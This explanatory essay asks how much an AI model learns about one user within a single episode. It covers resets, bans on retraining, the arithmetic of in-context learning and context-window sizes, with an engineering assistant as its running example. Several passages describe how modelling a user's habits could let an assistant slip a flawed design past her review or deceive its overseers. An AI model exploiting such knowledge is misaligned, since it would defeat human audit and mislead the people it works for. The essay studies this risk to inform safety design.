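# Long context windows and what an AI learns about one user within a single episode

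## Background: episodes, resets and why some designs keep an AI ignorant of its users

Most AI assistants today run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about four characters of English. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, which is a million or more in some current models. A reply draws on the text in the window and on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Ordinary use does not change the weights, but developers can change them later by retraining the model on new data.

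An episode is a stretch of interaction in which earlier events can still affect the model's later outputs. A reset ends the episode by clearing everything that built up during it, so the next episode starts from the same state as the first. Some safety proposals use resets to limit what an AI system knows about people. The developer resets the system at intervals and never retrains it on its users' data, so whatever it learns about a person during an episode is lost when the episode ends. This approach naturally suits a domain-restricted AI, which is meant to be expert in a field such as engineering or mathematics while knowing little about people.

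Suppose an engineering assistant works with one mechanical engineer for a year. She sends it an average of twenty requests on each of 250 working days, such as checking a bracket for fatigue, choosing a pump or shortening a note to a client. Each request and its reply make one exchange, so the year contains 5,000 exchanges. If her firm resets the assistant after every exchange, each exchange is a separate episode, and the assistant bases each reply on a single message. If the firm never resets it, the whole year is one episode, and the last reply can draw on as many of the 4,999 earlier exchanges as the window will hold.

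The reset is supposed to limit knowledge of the user, meaning whatever lets a model predict this person's traits, preferences or reactions better than those of an average person. The definition concerns prediction, not what, if anything, the model understands. For example, a model has knowledge of an engineer if it can predict that she will reject a design with welded joints that most engineers would accept, even if no file records her preference.

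### The case for keeping models of people out

The argument for keeping an AI ignorant of its users is older than today's assistants. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do more or less any intellectual task. Most safety research proposed to steer such a system by having it learn what people want from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant used the term "human models" for anything a system learns in this way, and for models of human thinking more generally. They urged researchers to put more work into designs that do without them.

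Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that human judgement is a better check on a system that does not model it. They imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its makers first test it on data from a fictional city, then on stranger fictional cities, and each time it returns a reasonable-looking plan with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has no model of human judges, a plan that looks good to humans is decent evidence of a good plan, since the system had little to work with besides knowledge of transit. If it does model the judges, some features of the plan may be there because they appeal to the judges. Looking good and being good overlap heavily, but human reviewers cannot see where they differ, because they have only the same human judgement that the system has modelled. Human models therefore raise the mutual information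 between the system's outputs and the audit, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and an audit is more useful when that quantity is low.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student who studies the material gets a score that reflects knowledge of it, but the more a student relies on past papers, the more the score reflects skill at passing tests. The comparison applies fairly directly to the engineering assistant, although they had no such product in mind. The engineer audits the assistant's work, and a year of designs that she accepted, queried or sent back is like a set of past papers from a single examiner.

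Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. When reviewers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, the cycle favours versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges, because it acts only between versions, while a system that models its judges meets it far more often, during its own optimisation.

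The other half of Kumar and Garrabrant's case concerns bugs. If the makers of an AGI have a sound theory of safety but implement it badly, errors will change how the system's behaviour depends on its knowledge in ways nobody intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that knowledge had little to do with people. In their toy example, accidentally flipping the sign of an objective matters less if the objective is puzzle solving than if it is close to human preferences. Their concern includes manipulation, and they write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model makes it easier for a system to break into secure systems, hide its activity and mislead its overseers, because it can infer what mistakes they might make and which loopholes they might miss.

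Defenders of the idea have since given more weight to monitoring. Someone inspecting a system's internal workings may one day be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but telling legitimate from manipulative reasoning about people looks much harder. If the system isn't supposed to model people at all, the inspector can use the easier test and treat any sign of human modelling as an alarm. Nobody has shown that the easier test is feasible either, so monitoring is a reason to want the restriction but no assurance that anyone can enforce it.

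*Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges a weakness in the whole approach, which is that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal at least a little about where they came from. A transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard to specify the task without describing them in some way. Abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them, especially if the designer tuned them to stand in for some human problem. The engineer's requests reveal much more than a puzzle would. A request to size a bracket shows which units she works in, which standard her employer follows and how much safety margin she likes, even if she writes nothing about herself. Restricting an assistant to engineering therefore only slows how quickly it learns about her.

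### Oversight, performance and what a reset can still protect

Critics' main objection to a rule against human models is that it would rule out much of the oversight that many safety methods require. A supervisor who grades only results, such as whether a proof checks or a simulated beam holds, need not reveal much about herself. But a system can reach a good result by bad means, so these methods also have the supervisor grade its reasoning. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is free of human judgement, so each of these grades carries information about the person who gave it. How much that matters depends on the task. In physics, feedback on the reasoning could multiply what is otherwise a small amount of human information. In sales or marketing it would add almost nothing, since the job already requires a detailed picture of people.

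The restriction also limits a system's usefulness by withholding information about what its users want. Each bit of that information halves the set of behaviours the system might adopt, until only the one its users want is left. The most useful systems will be those that gather the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly, but such systems will also understand people well, with all the dangers that follow. Kumar and Garrabrant grant much of this. They say that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, and that imitating human thought may be the best route to some abilities.

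Ignorance of people is a plausible safeguard for a system somewhat smarter than its overseers, because deceiving people requires a model of them. It may also be less reliable for a far more capable system with goals of its own, which would have reason to learn about the people around it and might do so quickly. On that view, how fast the system can learn about people once it has the material matters much more than what it knows at the start.

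These objections do not apply equally to a reset. Critics of human-free design worry mostly about training, when supervision shapes the weights. An assistant with fixed weights can have had all the supervised training its developer wants, and each reset will still erase what it has gathered about one engineer. Her colleagues can still read its outputs and check its calculations. The loss in performance is harder to avoid. Much of an assistant's convenience in its tenth month comes from not having to tell it again about the preferred supplier, the house style or the client who hates jargon. A firm that resets the assistant every morning has to repeat this information each day.

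A reset also leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so it cannot remove what the model learned about people in training. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people produced. Language models are trained on material that people produced, and their weights already hold a great deal about how people argue, what flatters them and what engineers tend to overlook. A language model therefore cannot be "domain-restricted" if the term means ignorant of people in general.

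A reset can keep the assistant ignorant of this particular engineer, but not of engineers in general. The fresh assistant may well produce a report that would reassure a typical reviewer, but it has no way to know that this reviewer skips the load tables whenever the summary cites a standard. Knowing her habits is more useful for getting a bad design past her than knowing how reviewers usually behave, and the assistant can learn them only from what she and her firm supply. It could do so [through the context window alone](the next section), with no change to its weights.

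### Limiting what an AI wants and limiting what it knows

The word "episode" also appears in safety designs that have a different purpose, so it is easy to confuse their benefits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) lists several separate ways to make an AI less dangerous. Developers can narrow its knowledge, limit its actions, or ensure that it plans only over a short horizon. Short episodes can narrow an AI's knowledge or shorten its planning horizon, depending on what happens at the boundary between episodes.

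*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a clear example of an episode that limits planning. It describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reinforcement learning agent that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. A very capable agent of this sort might gain power over people in order to control its own reward. To prevent this, the design puts the computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text the agent prints on a screen, types a response and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the remaining steps of the episode earn zero reward, and only then does the door open. Anything the agent causes in the outside world therefore comes too late to affect the rewards it is trying to maximise.

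The mathematics shows what the episode boundary does and does not cut off. At step j of episode i, the agent maximises the expected value of

r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1),

where r is the reward at each step and m is the number of steps in an episode. The sum stops at the end of the episode. The agent's beliefs follow a different rule. It holds a set of candidate models of the world, and gives each candidate ν the weight

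w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′),

where w(ν) is the candidate's starting weight, P(h | ν) is the probability of the history h if that candidate is true, and the sum runs over all candidates. Here h begins with the first step of the first episode. At the start of every new episode the agent takes the most probable candidate, given everything that has ever happened in the room, and plans with it. Its learning carries over in full.

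Much of that learning is about people. The operator types the observations and gives the rewards, so a model that predicts them well has to predict the operator. BoMAI also keeps a separate set of hypotheses about a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some episodes, and it calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the world or about how the mentor acts. Resetting these beliefs would undo the design, because the agent has to learn that outside power earns it nothing. The proof that it ends up unambitious holds only in the limit of many episodes, under assumptions about its starting beliefs and about how much memory different models of the world require.

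Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep the same rule for beliefs and acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to offer convincing solutions, while the procedure favours correct ones only as far as the operator can recognise them. They do not count this as a dangerous failure, since operators who discover a faulty answer can return better informed and ask, in the next episode, for the best argument against a new proposal. But the agent also returns better informed, with a longer record of what these operators found convincing. BoMAI's episodes do nothing to prevent this loss of independence, which worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

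A stateless episode, by contrast, starts with no information from earlier episodes, so the system loses what it learned about the person but keeps the aims it got from training. If the engineering assistant's weights somehow favoured a long-term goal, resetting it each evening would erase its notes on the engineer but not the goal. The discussion here concerns only this limit on knowledge.

BoMAI's incentive argument holds for long episodes as well as short ones, provided the door stays shut until the last reward is in. A limit on what the assistant knows, however, depends on episode length. After one exchange, the assistant has a single request from which to infer anything about the engineer. After a year without a reset, it may have thousands, and it would have been using a detailed picture of her for months before the reset cleared it. How long can an episode run before the reset stops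 limiting what the system learns about the person?

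## Why a ban on retraining does not stop a model learning about its user

A developer who promises never to retrain an assistant on its users' data is promising that the data won't change the assistant's weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, companies already freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, so even a user's praise in a chat has no effect on them.

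Yet the engineering assistant will answer the engineer differently in its tenth month than in its first week, unless her firm has reset it. Its weights are the same, but its context window now contains months of her requests, corrections and complaints. This difference comes from in-context learning, in which text in the context window changes a model's predictions while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3, and people now rely on it whenever they paste a document into a chat.

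### How fixed weights learn from a conversation

Suppose the engineer has sent back three designs with welded joints and now asks for another bracket. The assistant represents each token of her history as a vector, a list of numbers. In each of the model's many layers, the weights turn every token's vector into two more vectors, a key and a value. The key is roughly what later tokens can match against, and the value is the information that a match passes on. The model saves both in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. This cache grows with each exchange and is separate from the weights.

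Before it writes the next token, the model computes a query vector u and compares it with every key in the cache. This operation is attention, and its output is a weighted average of the values:

o(u) = Σ exp(u·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(u·kᵢ),

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and u·kᵢ is large when the query matches the key. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint, use the fact that this average splits exactly into two parts:

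o(u) = (1 − α) × (average over the present message) + α × (average over the history).

Here α is the history's share of the total matching score. If the scores add up to 3 for the tokens of the present message and 1 for the tokens of the history, α is 0.25, and the history contributes a quarter of the output. When the assistant chooses a joint, the query may match keys from the three rejected designs much better. If the history's scores then add up to 9 while the present message's stay at 3, α rises to 0.75, and the values from those exchanges pull the output towards bolts. Later layers repeat the operation, and the last one gives a probability for each possible next token. "Bolted" is now more probable than it would be without the history. A real model does the same arithmetic, but the matching is spread over many layers and is seldom this easy to follow.

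One of the two standard accounts of why this counts as learning is that the model does implicit Bayesian inference (Xie et al., 2022). Training exposes a model to many kinds of writer and situation, and the text in its window is evidence about which kind it is dealing with now. Each exchange adds weight to the possibilities under which that exchange was likely, much as BoMAI reweights its candidate models of the world after each step. The claim is that training a model to predict text makes it behave as though it followed such a rule, even though nobody programs the rule in.

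Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Akyürek and colleagues (2023) instead described in-context learning as gradient descent carried out by attention. Gradient descent is the procedure that trains the weights in the first place: measure the error, then adjust the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. The link is easiest to see in a simplified form of attention that drops the exponential and the division. The history's contribution is then W·u, where W is the matrix

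W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

One step of gradient descent produces exactly this matrix if it starts from zero, has a step size of one, and aims to predict each value from its key. When the model reads the history, it therefore does the arithmetic of a training step and stores the result in the cache. Chlon and Huang show that ordinary attention, with the exponential, also acts like an update to the weights, except that the model recomputes the step sizes for every query. A rule against changing the stored weights does not prevent either kind of update.

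Both accounts come from simplified models, one of language and one of linear regression. They make it plausible that context can have some of the same effects as retraining, but they give no way to calculate how large those effects are.

### How much retraining could add

Chlon and Huang put context and fine-tuning, which is retraining that adapts a finished model to new data, on a common scale. If a model gives probability p to what actually happens, it needs −log₂ p bits to encode that outcome, so a better prediction costs fewer bits. The gain from a history is the number of bits it saves compared with the same model without it. On average, for context and for fine-tuning alike,

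expected gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss.

In symbols, this is

E[gain] = I(Q; Z) + KL(P(Q) ‖ p₀(Q)) − E[KL(P(Q | Z) ‖ p(Q | Z))].

Q is whatever the model has to predict, and Z is its memory of the history, either the cache or the changed weights. P is the true probabilities, p₀ is the fresh model's probabilities, and p is the probabilities of the model with its memory. I is the mutual information. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits lost by predicting with the probabilities after the ‖ sign when those before it are true.

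An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the terms. The assistant has to predict whether the engineer will send back a new design with a welded joint, and she does. An assistant without her history gave this a probability of 1/16. Engineers at firms like hers send back 1/8 of such designs. The best possible prediction from her own history would be 1/2. The assistant with her history in its window gave 1/4.

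| Term | Comparison in the example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 1/2 from her history, against 1/8 for engineers in general | +2 |
| Prior repair | 1/8 for engineers in general, against 1/16 from the fresh assistant | +1 |
| Decoding loss | 1/2 from her history, against 1/4 from the assistant | −1 |
| Gain | 1/4 from the assistant, against 1/16 from the fresh assistant | +2 |

The law averages these comparisons over all outcomes and histories. Any of the three terms can be negative for a single prediction, but none is negative on average.

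The bits stored are the information the memory holds about this engineer's next decision. Prior repair corrects expectations that were wrong for everyone, so a colleague's history could correct them just as well. Chlon and Huang use prior repair to explain an earlier finding that examples with random labels still improve a model's answers. Such examples don't show which label is right, but they do show the format, the possible labels and the subject. Decoding loss is the gap between the best prediction the memory allows and the one the model makes. In the example, the assistant had the three rejected designs in its context and gave them too little weight.

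Repairing the model's prior only teaches it what an average engineer would do, so this does not count as knowledge of the user. Knowledge of the user is the number of bits stored minus the decoding loss, which leaves one bit in the example.

The consequence for a ban on retraining follows from one further fact. A model's cache keeps everything in its window, in the sense that the keys and values of the first layer are in general enough to reconstruct the text. When the whole history fits, nothing goes missing in storage. Let G be the largest gain that any method could extract from the history on average. Then

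gain from context = G − decoding loss in context,

gain from fine-tuning = G − information the new weights fail to store − decoding loss after fine-tuning.

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that fine-tuning can outperform context by at most the decoding loss in context. It reaches that maximum only if the new weights store all the relevant information and the model uses it perfectly. The ban therefore deprives the model only of what it fails to use from the text in its window.

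The size of that failure depends on the model. A developer can reduce it by releasing a model that reads long texts better, without training on anything this engineer wrote. An upgrade can therefore make a ban on retraining less effective even if the firm obeys the ban and doesn't change the episode length.

The bound limits fine-tuning's advantage averaged over what the engineer might do next, so its advantage on a particular prediction may be larger. The bound also assumes that fine-tuning uses only this engineer's history. A firm that fine-tunes on the histories of fifty engineers gives the model more information than one window held. The whole history must also fit in the window. If the provider drops older exchanges or replaces them with a summary, the cache no longer holds everything, and fine-tuning on the full record can recover what was lost. The bound does not give the size of the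 decoding loss, which can only be measured by experiment.

Chlon and Huang ran experiments on several kinds of model, most of them outside language. The cleanest used a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 104,000 weights. They trained it on artificial regression problems for which they could calculate every term of the law. When the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, while the estimated decoding loss was only 0.27 to 0.43 bits. Fine-tuning became the better choice as the data outgrew the window, and was first clearly better when there were sixteen times as many examples as the window held. The factor of sixteen is specific to this toy problem, but the shift toward fine-tuning as the data grows fits the theory.

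They compared context with fine-tuning on only one language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights and a window of 1,024 tokens. The results were mixed:

- **Shakespeare.** With four short passages in the window, fine-tuning on the same passages predicted unseen passages better than context did, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The unseen passages came from the same author but had no other connection with the four, so this advantage was all prior repair. Fine-tuning was better at picking up the general manner of the text.
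- **Recall of a 512-token document.** GPT-2 had to continue a passage from its first eight tokens. With the document in its window it needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token, against 5.44 to 6.64 after one pass of fine-tuning. Sixteen passes brought fine-tuning down to 0.23 to 0.36, which beat context.
- **A table of four facts.** The table held 12 bits of information, and GPT-2's answers reflected 5.14 of them, or 43%, although the whole table sat in its window.

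In an old, small model, then, decoding loss can be considerable, and heavy fine-tuning on a text can work better than putting it in context, even when it fits. Current models are far larger and are trained on much longer texts, so GPT-2's losses are a poor guide to theirs. The preprint also includes two newer language models, but those tests measured only how much a passage of evidence changed a verdict and did not compare context with fine-tuning. The mathematics does not depend on these experiments, but any claim that decoding loss is small in a modern assistant needs other evidence.

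Fine-tuning has drawbacks that help explain why a developer might choose context instead. Chlon and Huang point out that it adds no storage capacity, because new data change the same weights that already hold the model's general knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), collects evidence that this can damage a model. In one study, domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as researchers continued fine-tuning a model. In another, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety behaviour. Keeping one engineer's habits in a cache avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

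### Altman, Amodei and Patel on longer contexts

Some of the people who build these systems think context is a better place than weights for personal knowledge. At an event in 2025, an audience member asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether customising models through further training was a stopgap. He replied, in Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), that the ideal was a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context. A person would put their whole life into it, including every conversation, email and book, and a company would do the same with its data. The model "never retrains", and its weights never change to suit a customer. Altman said this was out of reach for now, since it would take a window a million times larger than a million tokens, but he called everything else a compromise. A developer could build this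 system and comply with a ban on retraining while defeating the ban's purpose.

In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive about the same issue in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei compared in-context learning to what people learn on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or more to read that much. His main example was programming, where a new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. He also said that users of Anthropic's coding tool seldom complain that the model has not spent a year at their company.

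Patel thought programming was a special case because the code is itself a written memory that a newcomer can consult. He considered his video editors more typical. Over many months they learn his audience's preferences and his own tastes, and no file contains all of it. He had built tools from language models for similar work, such as finding the best clips in a transcript, and rated the results about seven out of ten. But he had no way to help the model improve over time, as he could with an employee.

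He also doubted that long windows work as well as their size suggests. Windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, and he thought progress had slowed since. People also reported that models were worse at using the whole text when it was much longer than that. Amodei replied that this was an engineering problem. A provider has to hold the entire cache in its chips' memory, and a model trained on short texts may perform worse on long ones. Neither of them gave measurements.

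Part of Patel's case is weaker for the engineering assistant than for his editors. His editors' knowledge is hard to put in a window because nobody writes it down, but a long episode is recorded as it happens, so whenever the engineer returns a design and gives a reason, the reason goes into the window. The assistant never sees her remarks to a colleague across the desk, but retraining on the same transcripts would not supply them either. They are missing from G, the law's term for the most that any method can extract from the history.

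His doubt about length is more serious. If models use a smaller share of a longer history, decoding loss rises as the episode goes on, and the model loses more to the ban on retraining than it would in a short episode. He and Amodei were also arguing about the broader question of whether a model can do an entire job. An assistant can be a mediocre editor and still predict very well which cuts its employer will reject.

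### Learning a skill and learning a person

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, measured how well models learn new material from a text they are given. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Domain experts wrote them, spending about twenty hours on each context and its tasks. Some contexts describe things the experts invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real facts or draw on obscure and very recent material. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and contain everything a model needs to solve the task. When the researchers removed the contexts as a check, the solving rate fell below 1%.

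Given the contexts, ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. It ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied something in 61.5%, with some failures involving both. When asked to plan a drone delivery from a manual, Gemini 3 Pro left out the airspace request the manual called for and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination, although the user had given both.

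The necessary information was always in the window, so these failures are in effect decoding loss. They are evidence against any claim that a model automatically makes full use of what is in its window. They do not show that fine-tuning on the same texts would have worked better, because CL-bench compares models with one another, not context with retraining. Newer models may also score higher than these ten.

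The scoring is much stricter than a test of what an assistant has learned about its user needs to be. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them, so an answer that meets fifteen out of sixteen scores the same as one that meets none. GPT-5.1 marked the answers, and a human check of 100 of them found its judgements right more than 90% of the time. Partial knowledge of a user can still be useful. An assistant that raises its estimate of the chance that the engineer will reject a design from 1/8 to 1/4 has learned something about her, and acting on it will sometimes be enough to get a design past her.

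In CL-bench, tasks that asked a model to find and apply explicit legal or regulatory provisions were among the easier ones, and every model solved more than 29% of them. Tasks that asked a model to work out a pattern from records or to reason inside a simulated environment had an average solving rate of 11.8%. The engineer states much of what there is to know about her. She names her supplier, says she hates long summaries and corrects the units. The assistant would have to infer other things from scattered evidence, such as her habit of skipping the load tables whenever a summary cites a standard. By analogy with CL-bench, it should pick up the stated preferences early and the habits later and less reliably. The habits are also more useful for misleading her, so slow inference gives her some protection, though this probably will not last as models improve.

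Dou and colleagues also write that when a model learns from context, the knowledge is new but the model already has the reasoning ability. An assistant that cannot do fatigue analysis is unlikely to become good at it by reading one engineer's messages, so a developer would probably have to train it. Learning what the engineer wants is much easier, because the assistant can already draw welded and bolted joints, write long and short summaries, and work to a high or low safety margin. It only needs to find out which of these she prefers. For learning her preferences, context can do most of what retraining on her history would do, provided the history fits in the window and the model is reasonably good at using it.

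The GPT-2 results suggest that retraining keeps an advantage in correcting a model's prior, since fine-tuning absorbed the general manner of Shakespeare's text better than context did. For an engineering assistant, the equivalent would be learning how engineers at such firms usually write and make decisions. If a rule forbids training on the assistant's own users but not on other people, a developer can still teach the model this with material from other engineers.

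A ban on retraining still stops a developer from training on years of the engineer's exchanges, which could teach the model more about her than one window can hold. It also keeps what the model learns out of the weights, where it would survive a reset. But the ban has to cover more than the main model's weights. Hou and colleagues describe a field that used to think of learning as changing weights in a training stage, and now also places it in memory stores, libraries of reusable skills and updates during ordinary use. Transformer describes a Google design called Titans, in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. A developer could run such a module for a year on one engineer's work and truthfully say that nobody had retrained the main model.

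Even a ban that covers all of these mechanisms does not stop the assistant from learning during the current episode. It can learn from everything the engineer has written that still fits in the window. How much it can learn about her depends on the length of that text and how well the model uses it.

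## How much of a person fits in one context window

Within an episode, the engineering assistant can learn about the engineer only from text still in its context window. By a rule of thumb on an Anthropic help page, 500 pages of text come to about 200,000 tokens. GPT-3's window in 2020 was 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens in 2024, or about 2,500 pages.

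### Current windows and what holds them back

Context windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of that size for all four of the company's current models, including the cheapest. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, with the rest left for the reply. Models that a firm can download and run itself may have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a window of up to 256,000 tokens for Gemma 4.

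| Model | Context window (tokens) | Listed input price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | $2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | from $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | $10, or $20 for prompts above 272,000 tokens |
| Gemma 4 | up to 256,000 | none (free to download) |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year. Its essay used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, as an example of a modern model. At that rate, a million tokens in 2024 would have become 900 million by 2026, but the windows that Anthropic and OpenAI sell are still about a million tokens.

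Memory is one reason. The size of a model's key-value cache is

bytes = 2 × L × d × b × n,

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each key or value, b is the number of bytes per number and n is the number of tokens. Take an invented model with 80 layers, vectors of 1,000 numbers and 2 bytes per number. It needs 320,000 bytes for each token, and a history of a million tokens takes up 320 gigabytes. That is the memory for a single user's conversation, on top of what the weights need.

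This makes long windows expensive to serve. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but, according to Epoch, chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run. OpenAI passes some of the cost on by doubling the input price of any request above 272,000 tokens. The input for a reply to a 900,000-token history therefore costs $18, or $1.80 if OpenAI still has the history in its cache. A 700-token request to a freshly reset assistant costs less than a cent. Price gives a firm its own reason to keep episodes short, but not a dependable one, because a million tokens of input costs ten cents at Haiku 5.5's lowest rate.

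### Ten people and their AI companion

How quickly someone fills a window depends on how much they talk to the assistant. Outside researchers seldom see months of one person's conversations, because companies keep them private. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides ten such histories from a mobile app that gives each user an AI friend with a name and a mood. The ten people used the app for their own purposes, and told it about their families, their health and their worries. The companion wrote first on 217 of the 430 days with any messages.

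The ten histories contain 27,218 messages, of which the people sent 12,795, the companion sent 14,329, and the app inserted 94. All ten people consented to research use and release. The operator's own ethics committee approved the project, and no independent review board was involved. To anonymise the histories, the researchers had a language model rewrite every message, replacing names and other identifying details while keeping what the person had said. They also shifted each person's dates by a fixed amount, which preserves the exact number of days between messages.

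The last two columns of the table below, calculated from the released figures, show each person's average tokens per day between their first and last message and how long a million tokens would take at that pace.

| Person | Days | Messages | Tokens | Tokens per day | Time to fill a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U01 | 36 | 115 | 2,743 | 76 | 36 years |
| U02 | 101 | 173 | 11,662 | 115 | 24 years |
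| U03 | 46 | 173 | 4,493 | 98 | 28 years |
| U04 | 71 | 195 | 7,326 | 103 | 27 years |
| U05 | 46 | 420 | 12,086 | 263 | 10 years |
| U06 | 120 | 1,349 | 83,935 | 699 | 3.9 years |
| U07 | 42 | 2,005 | 95,760 | 2,280 | 1.2 years |
| U08 | 68 | 2,918 | 123,032 | 1,809 | 1.5 years |
| U09 | 111 | 7,243 | 621,374 | 5,598 | 179 days |
| U10 | 115 | 12,627 | 1,023,911 | 8,904 | 112 days |

U10 and the companion exchanged about 110 messages a day. GPT-3's window would have held less than a quarter of their average day. A 128,000-token window would have held two weeks of their messages, and a million-token window nearly four months. But eight of the ten histories fit entirely in 128,000 tokens, and each of those eight people would need more than a year to fill a million.

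Most of these people would take years to fill a million-token window, and until they did, the assistant would have their whole history in context. Only the two heaviest users would exceed a million tokens within a year. A developer therefore can't count on a full window to end the episode soon for most users.

Behnam and colleagues estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four, which gives totals about 20% higher than a standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. U10's history is 841,994 tokens by the tokenizer's count and would take about 137 days to fill the window, not 112. The rewriting may also have changed the length of messages. The release leaves out the photos people sent, so the real histories were somewhat larger than the text.

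The table shows how widely history length varies. U10's history is more than 370 times as long as U01's, so an average would describe neither user. The table covers only ten people who chose one app, so it doesn't represent companion users in general, let alone everyone who uses an assistant.

Behnam and colleagues also measured how much useful history would fall outside a smaller window. They identified 404 messages that depended on something outside the current thread, such as a friend the person had mentioned weeks before. For each one, they checked whether everything needed for a good reply lay within a given number of tokens before it. This check used only the positions of the messages and required no model.

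| Tokens before the message | Share of the 404 messages with everything they need |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 10.9% |
| 32,000 | 24.8% |
| 128,000 | 45.3% |
| 200,000 | 56.7% |
| 400,000 | 78.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Of the 404 messages, 336 came from U09 and U10, so the figures mostly describe people with very long histories. They also concern specific facts that a reply has to recall. A daily habit, like the engineer's skipping of load tables, would be visible in a much smaller window. Messages that depend on the distant past were also rare, making up 3.4% of a random sample. A shorter window would therefore make little difference to a companion app on most messages.

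### Ordinary chats and agent sessions

Most conversations with general assistants are far shorter than these. In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of real chats, the median conversation is a single exchange. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of a million-token window.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected longer conversations by paying 1,058 people to chat with one of twenty models about two tasks they chose, for up to ten minutes each. The median conversation had four exchanges, the median user message was 13 tokens long, and the median reply was 561. A typical conversation was therefore roughly 2,300 tokens, and a million-token window would hold about 435 of them. The user would have written only about 22,600 of those million tokens.

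That figure is rough, because medians don't reflect the few very long messages, and people doing a ten-minute paid task may not paste in the contracts and reports they would use at work. Even so, the assistant writes nearly all the text in an ordinary chat. RealCompanion is much more even, with people sending 47% of the messages. If messages on both sides were equally long, U10 would have written nearly half a million of the million tokens. The true figure is probably lower, because more than half of the companion's messages came with suggested replies, which people almost never used but which lengthen the transcript.

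A user's short messages add up over a conversation. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, studied 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public collection of chats by people in many countries, and counted only the users' words. The last message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had used in the whole conversation, and about 18% in conversations with at least five user messages. Tannenbaum found that these percentages mostly reflect how short the messages are, so they are not evidence that users had changed the subject.

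He also used simple rules to detect when someone gave a budget, a place, a purpose or another kind of requirement. About one in five follow-up messages added a kind of requirement that had not come up before. In 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the PRISM ones, the last message left out a kind that the user had given earlier. These details, which users give within the first few messages, are also evidence about the person.

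Agent sessions fill a window much faster. An agent is an assistant that carries out a task in many steps, and each file it opens and the output of each program it runs go into the window. Anthropic claims that its Fable 5 model stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, which is more than a single window holds. If an agent analyses a bridge bracket for the engineer, the window fills with material properties, mesh data, error messages and code, though she may have typed only one sentence.

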